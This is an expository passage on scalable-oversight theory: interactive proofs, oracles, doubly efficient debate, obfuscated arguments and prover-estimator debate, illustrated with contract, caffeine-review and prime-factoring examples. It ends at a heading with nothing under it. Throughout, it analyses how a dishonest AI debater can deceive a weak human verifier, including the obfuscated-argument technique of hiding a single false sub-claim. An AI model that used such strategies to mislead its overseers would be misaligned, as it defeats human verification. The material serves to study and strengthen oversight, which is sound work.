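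One way of questioning a single prover does work with every oracle, but it is far too unreliable to use. The verifier repeatedly halves a computation until one step is left, as in a debate about a long simulation, except that it chooses each half by tossing a coin. It then checks that step, querying the oracle if necessary. An honest prover always passes, but the verifier may choose a half that doesn't contain a dishonest prover's error. For a computation with 2^100 steps, it may catch a lie only once in 2^100 attempts. Chang and colleagues show that such protocols cover all of PSPACE if the verifier need only accept true claims with probability above one half and false claims with probability below one half, with no minimum gap between the two.

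Debate replaces the coin with an opponent who knows which half is false. The verifier again has only one real step to check, so the theorem that debate reaches PSPACE holds relative to every oracle. In the contract example, Alice might decide whether to include the first clause and Bob the second. The resulting contract then goes to the lawyer, who never has to judge one in which x₁ is 5. Similarly, cross-examination still works because Bob shows the judge a few answers that she can compare directly.

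| What the verifier relies on | Class without an oracle | Does the result hold with every oracle? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A written certificate | NP | Yes |
| A few bits of an encoded certificate | NP | No |
| Questions to one prover | PSPACE | No |
| Questions to two separated provers | NEXP | No |
| Debate | PSPACE | Yes |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Yes |

### Why one prover can't shorten the check

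Nobody will ask a lawyer 10^30 questions, as in the parity argument, but there is also a limit for checks of reasonable length. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no method with a single prover can save the verifier most of the work on such checks for every oracle. "ROM" stands for the random oracle model, in which all the oracle's answers are random and independent.

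Chiesa and colleagues picture one of the computations behind this result as a table of random bits with 2^m rows and m columns. Each row stands for a molecule, each column for a laboratory test, and a 0 means that the molecule passed that test. The claim is that some row is all zeros, meaning that some molecule passes every test. The two tables below, for m = 3, differ in one bit.

| Molecule | Results in table A | Results in table B |
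| --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 101 | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 110 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 111 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |

The claim is true of table A and false of table B. Each row of a random table has a 2^(−m) chance of being all zeros, so a table has one such row on average, and for large m about 37% of tables have none. Finding the row without help would mean searching a large part of the table, but someone who knows which row to look at can fully check the claim by reading that row's m bits.

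Now let m be 300, and suppose the verifier reads only k bits of the row. Consider a table with exactly one row of zeros, where an honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 2/3. Because the verifier reads only k of the row's 300 bits, there is at least one bit that it reads with probability at most k/300. Changing that bit to 1 makes the claim false, but a dishonest prover can still say exactly what the honest prover would have said before the change. The verifier can detect the change only by reading that bit, so it accepts the false claim with probability at least 2/3 − k/300. Soundness requires this probability to be at most 1/3, so k must be at least 100. If the verifier may make each kind of error only 1% of the time, k must be at least 294.

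Better questions would not help, because the dishonest prover answers every question as the honest one would. Encoding the record of the row, as in the PCP theorem, would not help either, because an encoding makes internal contradictions easy to spot and the dishonest prover's record has none. The record differs from the truth in a single answer, and only the oracle can reveal the difference.

Barbara and colleagues show that for some computations, the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle must grow in proportion to the length of the computation. This holds for any number of rounds, and even if soundness is only required against provers with limited time, so cryptography doesn't get around it. For a suitable computation, the cheating prover runs the honest prover's program with one oracle answer reversed, which takes hardly any extra work.

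They also prove a limit on how short the explanation can be. Suppose the verifier may read a million bits of the 300-column table, but the prover may send only 30 bits, which allows about 10^9 possible messages. For given coin tosses, the verifier can reach at most about 10^15 entries across all possible messages. The table has about 10^90 rows, so the verifier will almost certainly be unable to reach a row of zeros. In general, the length of the prover's messages must grow in proportion to the length of the row's name.

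The prover also can't keep the row secret. Chiesa and colleagues consider a prover who takes a table with no row of zeros, picks a row at random and pretends that all the bits in that row are 0. A sound verifier has to read something in that row, so it must learn which row it is. A company that wants to prove it has a molecule that passes every test would have to reveal the molecule's structure to the buyer. Chiesa and colleagues show that adding an opponent doesn't solve this problem.

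Adding an opponent solves the problem of length. Alice names a row that she claims is all zeros, Bob names a column where he says the bit is 1, and the judge reads that one bit. If Alice lied, an honest Bob who can read the row himself can always find such a column. Other protocols need only one prover but make further assumptions about the computation or the oracle.

### How much human judgement resembles an arbitrary oracle

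Chen and colleagues quote the 2025 position of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". The team's reason is that we can put questions to people, but can't write them down as circuits or ask them about points between yes and no. It treats the rule as a heuristic, and as a necessary condition rather than a sufficient one, and exempts tasks that a program can verify.

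The heuristic is reasonable advice on which theorems to build on, but a theorem's failure to relativize shows only that nobody can prove the protocol sound while assuming nothing about lawyers except that they answer questions. The protocol might still work with real lawyers. IP = PSPACE, for example, is true in the ordinary world but false relative to almost every oracle. Chang and colleagues published the oracle result to refute the idea that random oracles are a reliable guide to what is true without them.

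Hartmanis and colleagues also point out that a machine with polynomial memory can ask exponentially many questions over time, while a verifier can ask only polynomially many, and that some of the separations come from this difference in access. This objection is weaker against the result of Barbara and colleagues, where the full check of a row takes only m questions.

Real judgement also has structure that a random table lacks. In the table, passing 299 tests gives no information about the 300th. But a lawyer who has approved 199 clauses by the same drafter has some idea of what the last one will be like, and a chemist can often predict one test from another. Chiesa and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound assumes independent results. A verifier who could exploit such patterns might need far fewer questions. However, the patterns would have to hold where the prover chooses to lie,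 and a lie can be a single changed entry, such as a misplaced comma that costs millions in an otherwise ordinary contract.

One kind of structure is known to be enough. Guan and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Aaronson and Avi Wigderson that IP = PSPACE and the two-prover theorem hold for every oracle if the parties can also query a *low-degree extension* of it, a polynomial of low degree that agrees with the oracle on every real question and also has values at points such as (5, 20). In the contract example, the verifier would ask for J(5, 20), receive 22, and finish the sum-check.

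Such an extension also defeats the trick of changing one answer. Suppose the lawyer's verdict on the version with neither clause changes from 0 to 1. The polynomial then changes by (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), which is zero only if x₁ or x₂ is 1. Its value changes at 9,216 of the 97² = 9,409 points where it can be queried, so one random query detects the change about 98% of the time. Barbara and colleagues note that low-degree polynomials are far from one another, whereas their proof depends on pairs of oracles that are almost identical.

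It is hard to find someone who can answer at those points. Chen and colleagues have databases in mind. Any database has a low-degree extension, and a trusted computer that holds a million entries can compute the extension's value at any point by combining all of them. To do the same for a lawyer's judgement, somebody would first have to collect her verdict on every possible version of the contract.

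A developer could instead train a neural network to imitate the lawyer. A verifier can read the network's weights, so the classical protocols apply to it, but they would certify only the network's verdict. A dishonest prover would look for contracts on which the network and the lawyer differ.

### Stating the claim

Aaronson raises a more basic objection, that theorems such as IP = PSPACE apply only to formally stated claims. When OpenAI's alignment team recruited him in 2022, it wanted to know whether such theorems could show how a weak verifier might force a powerful AI to tell the truth. He asks how anyone would formalise "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and suggests that doing so may be "90% of the problem". He still hopes something useful will come of the approach.

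The oracle model answers part of this objection. Nobody has to define "fair", because the claim refers to the lawyer's verdicts instead. But the basic model assumes that those verdicts are correct.

But someone still has to write D, the program that chooses the questions and combines the answers. Chen and colleagues say that their verifier has a description of the computation but is too weak to carry it out. One open problem they list is how to handle tasks that nobody knows how to describe.

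For the contract with 200 clauses, D might query the lawyer about each clause and each pair of clauses, a total of 20,100 questions. A flawless protocol would then certify that she would approve every clause and every pair. If three clauses are harmless in pairs but ruinous together, the contract would still pass. Adding every group of three would take another 1,313,400 questions, and whoever writes D has to decide whether that is enough.

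Aaronson's own example is harder to check than the contract. A lawyer can read the clause, but "will do what I want" covers actions that the AI has not yet taken, in situations that nobody has described. D could ask a person about a sample of the model's past outputs, and a protocol could certify that the person would approve of them. Using that result to predict how the model will behave next year requires an argument about generalisation, which none of these theorems provides.

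## What do the doubly efficient debate theorems prove?

Debate works with any oracle, including a lawyer or a physician, but the 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The honest debater might be able to win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real model can do. In their theory of *doubly efficient debate* (published in 2023 and presented at ICML in 2024), Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead limit the honest debater to polynomial time and count how often the verifier has to ask a person.

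The main example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Her plan, written in ordinary language, is to search the literature, drop every study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, pool the results statistically, and measure how much the studies differ. An AI model carries out the plan. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, and the researcher has no time to read all the studies.

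### The definition

In the formal version, the plan is a program M that runs for T steps on a question x, and an oracle O answers M's questions of judgement. Alice claims that M ends with "yes", and Bob claims that it doesn't. A debate protocol consists of an honest strategy for Alice, an honest strategy for Bob, and the verifier's procedure. Its costs are the running time of the honest strategies, the running time of the verifier, and the number of questions that the verifier puts to the oracle. For some constants c > 1/2 > s, it must satisfy two conditions:

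- If "yes" is correct and Alice is honest, the verifier sides with her with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- If "no" is correct and Bob is honest, the verifier sides with Alice with probability at most s, whatever she does.

The dishonest side may have unlimited computing power. The protocol is *doubly efficient* if the honest strategies run in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work. The verifier's running time may grow only in proportion to the length of x and the length l of one oracle question, and the number of oracle questions must grow more slowly than the length of x, or ideally stay constant.

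Irving and colleagues called it an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. For the protocols below, it is a theorem that lying is harder, since an honest debater with limited time has a winning strategy against a liar with unlimited time. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find that strategy.

The debaters' access to the oracle represents a model's ability to predict what people would say, while the verifier's access represents actually asking people. The number of questions the verifier asks the oracle is therefore the number of human judgements each training debate needs. After training, the debate continues without people, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the verifier in this theory is an efficient algorithm, while people's judgements define what counts as correct.

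These limits also restrict what the theorems cover. Anyone could run the two honest strategies against each other in polynomial time and read off the verdict, so doubly efficient debate can't settle questions that the honest debaters could not have settled alone. The 2018 theorem, by contrast, covers all of PSPACE. Doubly efficient debate saves work for the verifier, and above all for the people who provide judgements.

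### Halving the computation

Suppose for now that people always give the same answer to the same question. The simplest protocol uses the halving method from the 2018 proposal, and Alice states the program's entire memory at each midpoint. Twenty rounds reduce a million steps to one, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. The verifier then checks that step by asking a person at most one question.

In the debate about primes, Bob needed to know counts that take exponentially long to compute. Here he only has to run the program from the start of the disputed stretch to its midpoint and compare the result with Alice's. If they differ, there is an error in the first half, and otherwise there must be one in the second. For a million-step program, he runs 500,000 + 250,000 + 125,000 steps and so on, which adds up to less than one full run.

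If the program uses S bits of memory, each honest debater needs O(T log T) time, the verifier needs O(S log T) time, and people answer a constant number of questions. The verifier's time depends on S because it reads a full memory state in every round. Halfway through the caffeine review, the memory might contain 50,000 words of notes on the studies so far, and twenty such states would total a million words. A computer can read that much, but a person trying to follow the debate could not.

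In the best comparable single-prover method, by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, the verifier's time grows with S² instead of S. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it was an open problem whether one prover could match the debate. The single-prover method also relies on the PCP theorem, so it doesn't work with a black-box oracle.

### Referees for hired computers

Cryptographers had already used this kind of argument between machines. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) consider a client who hires several servers to run the same program and wants the right result as long as at least one server is honest. When the servers disagree, a protocol with logarithmically many rounds settles the dispute. The servers use a hash function to send short digests instead of whole memory states. The researchers built a prototype, Quin, for ordinary Windows programs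 and tested it on live cloud servers.

*Verde* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. If companies hired to train the same network return different results, a referee finds the first training step where their records diverge, and then the first operation within that step where they diverge. If every company is dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong result. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the approach to judging the quality of black-box models, using two competing provers, one of which is honest.

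The hash function lets the referee settle these disputes with little computation, but it protects only against cheaters with limited computing power. The referee can also carry out the disputed operation itself. In the caffeine review, the disputed operation may be a judgement, which requires asking a person.

### Pointing to one step

The next protocol removes the dependence on memory and uses no hash function. Alice writes the whole transcript of the computation. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on. The verifier reads only those entries and checks that one step.

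In the caffeine review, Alice might write in her transcript that she excluded study 212 because it has a clear methodological flaw. Bob points to that entry, and the verifier sends the study to a person and asks whether it has such a flaw. Alice wins the debate if the person says yes, and Bob wins otherwise.

This works because the final answer can be wrong only if at least one entry doesn't follow correctly from the entries it depends on. An honest Bob can find such an entry by running the program himself and comparing his entries with Alice's. If Alice is honest, every entry passes, so Bob has no error to point to.

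The honest debaters again need O(T log T) time, and the number of questions to people is again constant, but the verifier's time falls to O(l log T). Brown-Cohen and colleagues classify the protocol as debate with cross-examination, which by their definition lets the verifier consult selected parts of the transcript. Cross-examination with computationally unlimited provers can decide any problem in NEXP, but here T must be polynomial because Alice has to write out the transcript.

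### Answers that vary from person to person

People disagree about whether a study is flawed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each answer as a random draw, as if the verifier picked a person at random and recorded what that person said. The program then outputs "yes" with some probability, and the debate is about whether this probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3.

Pointing to a wrong entry no longer works. If three-quarters of people would call study 212 flawed, neither "flawed" nor "not flawed" is a wrong entry. Alice could record whichever answer suited her for each study, and every one of her entries would be something that a real person might have said. The protocol therefore takes the choice away from her. For each entry in the transcript:

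1. Alice states the probability that the entry is 1, given the entries it depends on. For study 212, with 1 meaning "flawed", she says 0.75.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. Suppose these are 0.62 and 0.71.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, which leaves 0.33. The entry is 1 if the result is at most Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise. Here it is 1.
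4. Bob either lets the entry stand or stops the debate.

The result is random as long as one debater is honest. If Bob's copy picks a number uniformly at random, the fractional part of the sum is also uniform, whatever number Alice's copy gives. The copies must not communicate, because a copy with access to the other's number could choose its own to produce any result.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides the outcome. If he stops it at study 212, the verifier asks many people whether the study has a clear flaw and compares the share who say yes with Alice's 0.75. Alice wins if the two numbers are close enough. Otherwise, Bob wins.

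However, Alice could still shade every probability by an amount too small for anyone to detect. Over a million steps, such changes might add up and reverse the outcome. The theorem excludes this by requiring that M be *K-Lipschitz* at the oracle O, which means that for every question x and every alternative oracle O′,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · max_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

The right-hand side contains the largest change in the answer to any single question z. Under this condition, a small error about how people answer can change the final outcome by at most K times the size of that error.

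Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the mean of many people's answers, which is robust in this way, with their XOR, which depends on whether an odd number of people say yes. Suppose 1,000 people are all certain to say no, so the number of yeses is zero, which is even. If each person instead had a 0.1% chance of saying yes, the number would be odd about 43% of the time. The same change would raise the probability of "yes" only from 0 to 0.1% for a program that reports the answer of one person picked at random. K is about 1 for that program and about 1,000 for the XOR.

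Every program with T steps meets the condition for some K proportional to T, but a K that large makes the theorem useless, because the verifier asks people O(K²) questions. This saves work only if K is well below √T, which is 1,000 for a million steps. K is hard to estimate for a plan written in prose. If nearly all the caffeine studies agree, slightly different opinions about their flaws will hardly affect the conclusion. But if the conclusion depends on whether a pooled result just passes a threshold, small shifts in opinion could reverse it.

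Later protocols need stability too. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, proves worst-case guarantees for problems that are sufficiently stable.

### How large the constant is

With K fixed, the number of questions to people is a constant, whether the program takes a thousand steps or a trillion. The published protocol sets it at

r = 192 d² ln 100, where d is 150K rounded up.

For K = 1, d is 150, so r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. If Bob stops the debate at study 212, the verifier has to collect that many answers about that one study. It rules against Alice if the share of yeses differs from her stated probability by at least 1/(4d) = 1/600. If she stated 75%, she wins only if the share lies between 74.83% and 75.17%.

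The proof in the paper's appendix shows why the numbers are so large. Alice's stated probabilities amount to an alternative oracle O′. As long as an honest Bob lets the debate continue, O′ is almost certainly within 1/d of the real oracle, so the Lipschitz condition keeps the change in the outcome below K/d, which is at most 1/150. Bob and the verifier may also make sampling errors. Altogether, a false claim wins with probability at most

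1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

A true claim wins with probability at least 3/5.

The verifier's estimate must be within 1/(8d) of the truth, which is 1/1,200 for K = 1, with at most a 1/50 chance of a larger error. The proof bounds that chance after N samples by 2e^(−N/(192d²)). Setting N to 192 d² ln 100 makes the bound exactly 1/50 and gives the figure of 20 million samples. This bound is loose, and Hoeffding's inequality, another textbook bound, gives the same assurance with a sixth of the samples, or about 3.3 million.

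Irving and his co-authors also formalized the theorem in Lean, mainly to learn the language. Irving (2023) announced the code in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, where he called the result a fairly simple theorem and the paper "just a baby step". The code differs from the paper in a few ways. It builds the coin toss into the protocol as outside randomness, so the debaters don't have to produce it together. According to the code's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, it measures time only by the number of oracle queries and doesn't cover memory. It also needs the Lipschitz condition only for the question in dispute, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

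The Lean version also uses different constants, which the paper advises readers to trust if they are unsure. The Lean proof therefore shows that a protocol of this kind works, but doesn't verify the figure of 20 million. The paper's theorem gives only a bound of O(K²) on the number of questions.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which analyses the same protocol, describes it as extending reliable oversight to computations that the verifier couldn't feasibly perform itself. With the published constants and K = 1, however, the debate saves human answers only if the program would ask for more than about 20 million of them. If the caffeine review involves 5,000 judgements, people could supply all the answers without a debate, and a computer could do the rest. The result would be right with probability above 2/3, which is better than the 3/5 that the debate guarantees.

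A single verdict that may be wrong 40% of the time is also of little use. Reducing the error to 1% by majority verdict takes about 130 debates, and Bob may stop every one, triggering another 20 million questions each time.

The proof also requires a lot of the honest debaters. An honest Alice estimates each probability by sampling her own predictions of human judgement 192 d² ln(100T) times. For K = 1 and a million steps, this is about 80 million simulated judgements per step. An AI that could state the probability directly would not need to sample, but it would have to be accurate to within 1/1,200 at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their model may attribute too much power to AI systems here, and ask whether debaters with an approximately correct oracle would be good enough.

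Better proofs could reduce these numbers considerably. In practice, a few raters and a looser tolerance may be enough, but a developer who used them would be relying on the general idea of the protocol without the theorem's guarantee.

### When the model writes the plan

So far, the researcher has supplied the plan. In the last version, she asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and tells the model to produce a plan, justify each step and carry it out. The plan and its justification together form a witness w. The program M now first checks that each step of the plan is clearly correct, which takes many human judgements, and then executes the plan.

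Alice writes w, and the debate about M proceeds as before. If people's answers are fixed, Bob points to one bad step in either the justification or the execution. If the answers vary, the debaters use the protocol with random numbers. The formulas for the resources required stay the same, but T is now the time needed to check the witness and execute the plan.

| Protocol | Honest debaters' time | Verifier's time | Questions to people |
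| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halving | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Pointing to one step, with or without a witness | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Varying answers, with or without a witness | O(K² T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

This partly answers the objection that somebody has to write the program that chooses the questions. Alice can write it, and people only have to recognise a good justification. But a plan still passes if people would overlook its flaw, because the theory defines correctness by their judgements.

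Alice's strategy runs in polynomial time *given* the witness w. The theorem doesn't cover finding w, which may be as hard as any problem in NP. If she can't find a convincing plan, she loses even if caffeine does improve learning, so her defeat shows only that she didn't justify the claim. To establish that caffeine has no effect, someone would have to defend that claim with its own witness.

### How many bits the verifier has to read

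*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures a different quantity, the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function. This is the smallest number of bits that a verifier must read, from the question and the debate together, for the honest debater to be sure of winning.

For a circuit of s logic gates with two inputs each, Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob writes the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, which takes log₂ s bits. The verifier reads that number and Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs, for a total of log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit of 2^20 gates, or about a million, the total is 23 bits.

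For shallow circuits, another method may let the verifier read slightly fewer bits. Starting from the final gate, the debaters take turns pointing to one of the current gate's inputs until they reach a bit of the question. The verifier follows this path and reads at most one bit per layer, plus one more. For a circuit with 10 layers and 1,023 gates, this comes to 11 bits instead of 13.

No method can do much better. A verifier who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, has fewer than 2^k positions it could ever read. If each of the question's n bits can affect the answer, the verifier must be able to read any of them, so k must be at least log₂ n. For a question of a million bits, that is about 20. Choosing the bits at random saves at most about three bits if the verifier must be right two-thirds of the time. The 1995 theorem of Condon and colleagues, where the judge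 reads only a constant number of bits of the debate, is consistent with this limit because its count leaves out the bits of the question.

The main theorem of *Debate is efficient with your time* states that O(log n) bits are enough for exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. These are the functions a machine can compute with polynomial memory and an "advice" string of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself.

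One half of the proof starts with any debate that a polynomial-time verifier can judge. Such debates can decide every problem in PSPACE. After the debate, Alice writes out the verifier's computation gate by gate, and Bob points to a bad gate. A new verifier then checks only that gate instead of judging the whole debate. Because the old verifier's circuit has polynomially many gates, the new verifier reads only O(log n) bits.

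For the other half, suppose a verifier reads only O(log n) bits. Across all the bit sequences it might see, it can read only polynomially many positions in the debate. The debaters can skip the rounds it could never read, so the debate has polynomial length. The advice string is a polynomial-size table that lists which bit the verifier reads next after each possible sequence of bits, and what it finally decides.

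If the original verifier's circuit has n³ gates, the method needs only 63 bits for a million-bit question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that about 20 queries are enough, however complex the problem. That is too optimistic, because 20 is the lower bound, and O(log n) hides a factor that depends on the problem.

Proving that some problem needs more is likely to be difficult. A proof that a problem in NP needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits would also prove that any circuit for it has at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound the paper cites for problems in NP is about 5n.

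The new measure counts the bits the judge reads, not human judgements. The model also differs from the earlier one, because the debaters again have unlimited computing power, the answer is an exact mathematical function, and nobody consults an oracle. The measure doesn't include the length of the debate. For a circuit with 2^200 gates, the judge reads only 203 bits, but Alice would first have to write down 2^200 values. This isn't a problem for a circuit of a million gates, because each debater only has to evaluate the circuit once.

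Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. Reading one entry of a transcript takes a moment, but deciding whether study 212 has a clear flaw may take an afternoon. The paper lists debaters with limited time and oracles for human values among its open problems, so the figure of 23 bits is not an estimate of how long a person would need.

### Reasoning that a person could have checked

The doubly efficient debate theorems apply only to reasoning that someone can write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it a key requirement that the models can set out their reasoning in natural language, however long, so that people with enough time could check all of it. The caffeine review meets this requirement because a team of experts could read every study and check every step, although with the debate they don't have to.

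A model might instead reject a study as fabricated because the data resemble a pattern it learned from millions of other papers. If it can't break that impression into steps, the transcript contains a single entry, "this study is fabricated". Bob can point to the entry, but the people the verifier asks can't judge it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that very powerful AI systems may carry out computations like this, which take polynomial time but have no polynomial-length transcript that a person could verify.

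The 2018 form of debate can in principle explore an exponentially long argument without anyone writing it out. But it also lets a dishonest debater quickly produce an obfuscated argument whose flaw would take the honest debater exponential time to find. The paper left open, among other questions, whether some intermediate model lets the honest side win efficiently without a transcript that people could check.

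## What happens when the honest debater cannot find the flaw?

OpenAI's 2019 physics debates used puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Cross-examination helped against debaters who exploited ambiguous words, but Barnes and colleagues noticed that a dishonest debater could still win with an argument too big for either side to understand. Under the rules, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

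In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so there must be a flaw somewhere, but neither can find it with feasible effort. Barnes and Christiano (2020) gave these arguments that name in *Debate update* and reported that, as far as they could tell, someone could build one for every physics question they had studied.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater says the number is composite because it fails a fast test for primes, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these two claims about factors is false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number.

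The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof must contain an error somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments. Every step she checks in the honest one is correct, but so is almost every step she checks in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring, which would make a failure to find an error informative. They found nothing comparable in the physics arguments.

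Their version in formal logic shows how little skill the trick takes. To defend a false claim F, a debater can pick any statement A that has a 50% chance of being true as far as anyone knows, and assert both A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). If A is true, the second claim is false, and otherwise the first is, so exactly one is false and nobody knows which. The debater can split any claim G further by picking another uncertain statement B and asserting B ⇒ G and (B ⇒ G) ⇒ G. If G is false, exactly one of these is false. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 parts, one of which is false, and even the debater doesn't know which.

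In the physics debates, the dishonest debater did something similar with ordinary sentences. It chose a sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were right, had about even odds of being true if its answer were wrong, and sounded like something an honest debater would say.

An honest argument can look much the same. An expert may reach her answer through intuitions that a layperson can't check, and then has to build a longer argument that the layperson can follow. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest arguments as trees for comparison. Each tree had about 30 claims when less than half of it was filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

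### The assumption that fails

The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE is about optimal play. Whenever the dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts, the honest one must pick a false part. The theorem assumes the honest debater has unlimited computing power to find it, which would also be enough to factor RSA-2048. That assumption fails when both debaters have limited computing power. Making them equally capable doesn't solve the problem, because the dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either.

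Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA, the version of NP in which the verifier may toss coins while checking a written certificate. The opponent then does not expand the range of claims the judge can check from one written argument.

*Recursive debate*, in which the debaters split a claim and then split one of its parts, was meant to avoid writing out the full explanation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives an example. Suppose a model reaches an answer in 1,000 steps that make sense to the model, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob names a false one, and Alice expands only that one, so they go through about 2,000 steps. But if Bob can't tell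 which step is false, he has to expand them all. Doubly efficient debate avoids this problem only by having Alice write out all million steps.

The same post explores a way for Bob to expose a bluff. If Alice pretends to know which ranges contain a factor, Bob can multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of her about the product. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she lies. This works only if Bob can produce solved problems that look just like the real ones, which isn't always possible. For example, if the problem is to find an input for which a cryptographic hash function gives one particular output, producing a solved example is as hard as solving the problem. A commenter also pointed out that the copy could say "I don't know". The reply conceded that this would count against Alice only if Bob's problem were provably about as hard as the original, which nobody knew how to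 formalise.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. The main theorem in their first version contained an error, which three new co-authors found and fixed. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version. Alice, the *prover*, splits claims into sub-claims, and Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely the sub-claims are to be true.

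1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". Alice gets a small opening reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
2. Alice splits the claim into q sub-claims. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false among them.
3. Bob's new numbers imply a probability for the claim that Alice has just split. If this differs from the number he gave before, Alice wins the difference from him, provided she correctly said whether his earlier number was too high or too low. If she got the direction wrong, she pays him the difference.
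4. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
5. After d splits, the judge decides whether the last sub-claim is true. Alice wins or pays the difference between the verdict and Bob's number in the same way.

The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so the judge's verdict counts most.

Suppose N is the product of two large primes, but Alice says N is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor of N. One of these claims is false. To keep the numbers small, suppose that after three splits the judge can check the remaining range herself.

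Bob runs the fast test, so he knows that N is composite and gives "N is prime" a probability of zero. He doesn't know where the factor is, so he says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with the zero he gave earlier, so Alice wins nothing. She picks a range and splits it into ten again. Bob now gives each part a 99% chance of being free of factors, and after the third split he raises this to 99.9%.

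Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she says that Bob's 99.9% is too low, she is right 999 times in 1,000 and wins 0.001 each time. The other time, the range contains the factor and she loses 0.999. On average she wins

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

In the older form of debate, Bob would have had to guess the right range three times in a row, and he would have failed to expose Alice's lie 999 times in 1,000. In the newer form, Alice has to know where Bob's numbers are wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob can safely admit that he doesn't know where it is.

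Most arguments are less symmetrical than this one, so equal probabilities won't always work. Bob needs probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions, with any test she could feasibly run. The proof shows that such probabilities exist by repeatedly correcting Bob's numbers. He starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. Whenever a test based on Alice's abilities reveals a bias of at least δ, the procedure shifts his numbers to reduce it. This kind of correction is called online gradient descent, and standard results about it imply that no such test remains after a number of corrections proportional to 2^q/δ².

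### Why Alice needs a stable argument

Now suppose that N is prime, and that Alice honestly argues for this with the same thousand ranges. A dishonest Bob can say that N is certainly composite and then give the same numbers as before, which are consistent at every split. The judge finds no factor in the final range, which Bob called 99.9% safe, so Bob loses only 0.001. That loss reflects only his small lie about the final range, even though his claim about N was a big lie.

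The theorem therefore guarantees an honest Alice a worthwhile reward only if her argument is *stable*. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the whole claim is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are linked. For the ten ranges, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each range can make it certain that one of them is wrong.

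If the designers set ρ to 4 and allow three splits, an honest Alice with a stable argument wins at least 1/4⁴ = 1/256, or about 0.004, on average, whatever Bob does. With the thousand ranges, she might win only 0.001. A liar's average winnings can get as close to zero as Bob's computing power allows.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that only the honest prover needs a stable argument. If Alice gives an unstable argument, Bob can still stop her from gaining from a lie, but he may also defeat her when she is telling the truth. The protocol is therefore safe, but a judge could achieve the same safety by rejecting every long argument. The protocol's usefulness depends on how many true claims have stable arguments that Alice can find.

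### What the theorem guarantees

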